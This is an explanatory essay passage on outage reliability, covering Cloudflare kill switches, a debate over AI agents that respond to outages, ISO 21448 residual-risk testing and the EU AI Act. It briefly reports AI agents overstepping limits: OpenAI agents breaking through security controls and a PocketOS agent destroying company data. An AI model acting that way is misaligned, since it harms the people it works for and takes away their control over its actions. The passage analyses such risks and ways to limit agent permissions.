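Cloudflare's December outage is another example. Engineers turned off the testing tool with a kill switch designed to disable malfunctioning firewall rules quickly. This was standard procedure and the switch had helped in earlier incidents, but nobody had ever used it on a rule that runs other rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code tried to read the rule's results, which didn't exist, and failed. That bug had gone unnoticed for years. Seventeen days before the outage, Cloudflare had listed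 more global kill switches among its planned repairs.

Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own security products, so a network failure can lock out the engineers who need to repair it. To break this dependency, the company built backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practiced using them in April 2026.

Even a successful repair can cause trouble. After engineers restored the good feature file in November, so many customers tried to log in at once that the dashboard became unreliable again for about 50 minutes.

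Kill switches and backups are still worth having. Fault injection could have found the December bug, which was in a rarely used combination of switch and rule type, if someone had tried the switch on every type of rule. An analyst can also check each defense for common-cause failures, such as a backup login that relies on the main login's servers.

### Agents that repair outages

Companies are starting to use AI agents to respond to failures, and engineers disagree about whether this will make outages better or worse.

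In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), Boris Tane argues for having AI agents investigate weak signals, such as a small rise in response times. Companies set their alarms to ignore these signals because they don't want to wake an engineer for each one. An agent could investigate them all and call a person only for a problem it can't solve, with the evidence already collected. Tane sells a product of this kind, but he suggests a cautious trial in which a team gives an agent read-only access, has it diagnose one noisy alarm for two weeks, and counts how often the engineers notice something it missed.

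Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a case in which about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude found that they disappeared when someone turned on a feature setting that morning. Cloudflare's staff struggled for two hours in November to trace a problem back to a seemingly unrelated change like this one. Anthropic sells Claude and chose to report this one success, so the case doesn't show how often such diagnoses are right.

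Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied to Tane the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Hochstein expects agents to fix many outages. But a controller that can handle more situations has to be more complex, which makes its behavior harder for people to predict. An agent will eventually meet a problem it can't solve, try to repair it anyway and make it worse. The people who step in will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done, perhaps while it is still making changes. Hochstein cites how OpenAI's agents broke through security controls as evidence that agents pursue goals in ways no colleague would.

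This is a forecast, and Hochstein names no outage that has followed the full pattern. The PocketOS deletion came close. An agent destroyed the company's data while trying to fix a credentials problem, but it was doing routine work rather than responding to an outage.

Both writers could be right. Suppose a company has 100 outages a year, and each takes an engineer an hour to fix. If an agent fixes 95 of them without help, the company saves time unless the remaining five take more than 20 hours each. Results from most weeks would support Tane. But one very long outage could cost the company more than the saved hours were worth, because customers have to sit through all of it, even if the average outage is short.

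The disagreement depends largely on what the agent may do without permission. Hochstein's scenario requires an agent that can change the live system by itself. Tane wants most investigations to end in a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects, although his design also allows automatic fixes. A company could let an agent read everything and make one reversible change, then require it to stop and call someone if the problem persists. Google's *AI in SRE*, on the company's use of AI to run its services, similarly describes strict limits on what agents can do and nightly tests of their readiness.

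### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The car industry has a standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that remain unknown when a product is released. It deals with vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing has broken. ISO (2022) attributes this behavior to limits of the technology or an incomplete specification, which cause harm when a *triggering condition* occurs. The standard covers remote assistance and communication with a back office, so a robotaxi's wait for an agent falls within its scope. It excludes cyberattacks, and ISO's catalog lists it as due for revision.

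The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), an unknown hazardous scenario becomes known when a test reveals it, and engineers then change the system until the risk is acceptable.

Some unknown hazards will remain, and the manufacturer must produce evidence that the risk from them is low enough. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain the calculation for an automatic braking system that might brake without cause. The standard's example compares unwanted braking with the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If the acceptable rate is one event in *B* kilometers, and events occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in a test of *τ*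 kilometers is

P(no events) = e^(−*τ*/*B*)

To reduce this chance to 5%, the test must cover about 3*B* kilometers without an event. If 100 cars each drove 500 kilometers a day, this would take 60 days for a *B* of one million (an invented figure) and 82 years for a *B* of 500 million. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that this approach is not feasible for highly automated cars, and that no alternative can yet fully replace road testing.

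Couplings also undermine the assumption that events are independent. If a city has a major blackout once every three years, a 60-day test has about a 5% chance of including one. Even if the test did include a blackout, 100 cars might not send enough requests to overload the agents who would later serve 1,000.

ISO 21448 therefore also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles after release. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that developers may overlook a hazard, and give the example of a team that works around the clock to review every emergency maneuver in which a car brings itself to safety. If such maneuvers cluster in one area, preset criteria require an immediate shutdown there. With a rule like this, Waymo's managers would not have had to guess when the power would return.

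ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For other AI systems, the European Union's AI Act contains a partial counterpart. It requires providers of high-risk systems to analyze known and reasonably foreseeable risks, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the system after release. The Act deals with risks that nobody foresaw mainly through that monitoring, whereas ISO 21448 also requires evidence about them before release. The Act classifies systems by purpose, so an agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, while the grocery shop's ordering agent probably would not.

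The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, voluntary guidance for robots and other autonomous systems, goes further in one respect. It recommends monitoring every assumption that a system's safety depends on and that could stop being true in use. Its example is a camera that needs a minimum level of light. The Thai eye clinics could have checked their light levels with a cheap meter. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the assumption to monitor was that the machines were offline.

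A company could apply the car industry's calculation to an agent, but it would have trouble keeping the result current. To show with the same confidence that an agent does serious harm in fewer than one task in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 tasks without an incident. At 1,000 tasks a day, that takes a month. If the company adds a new tool every week, the agent changes several times during the test, so the result never fully applies to the current version.
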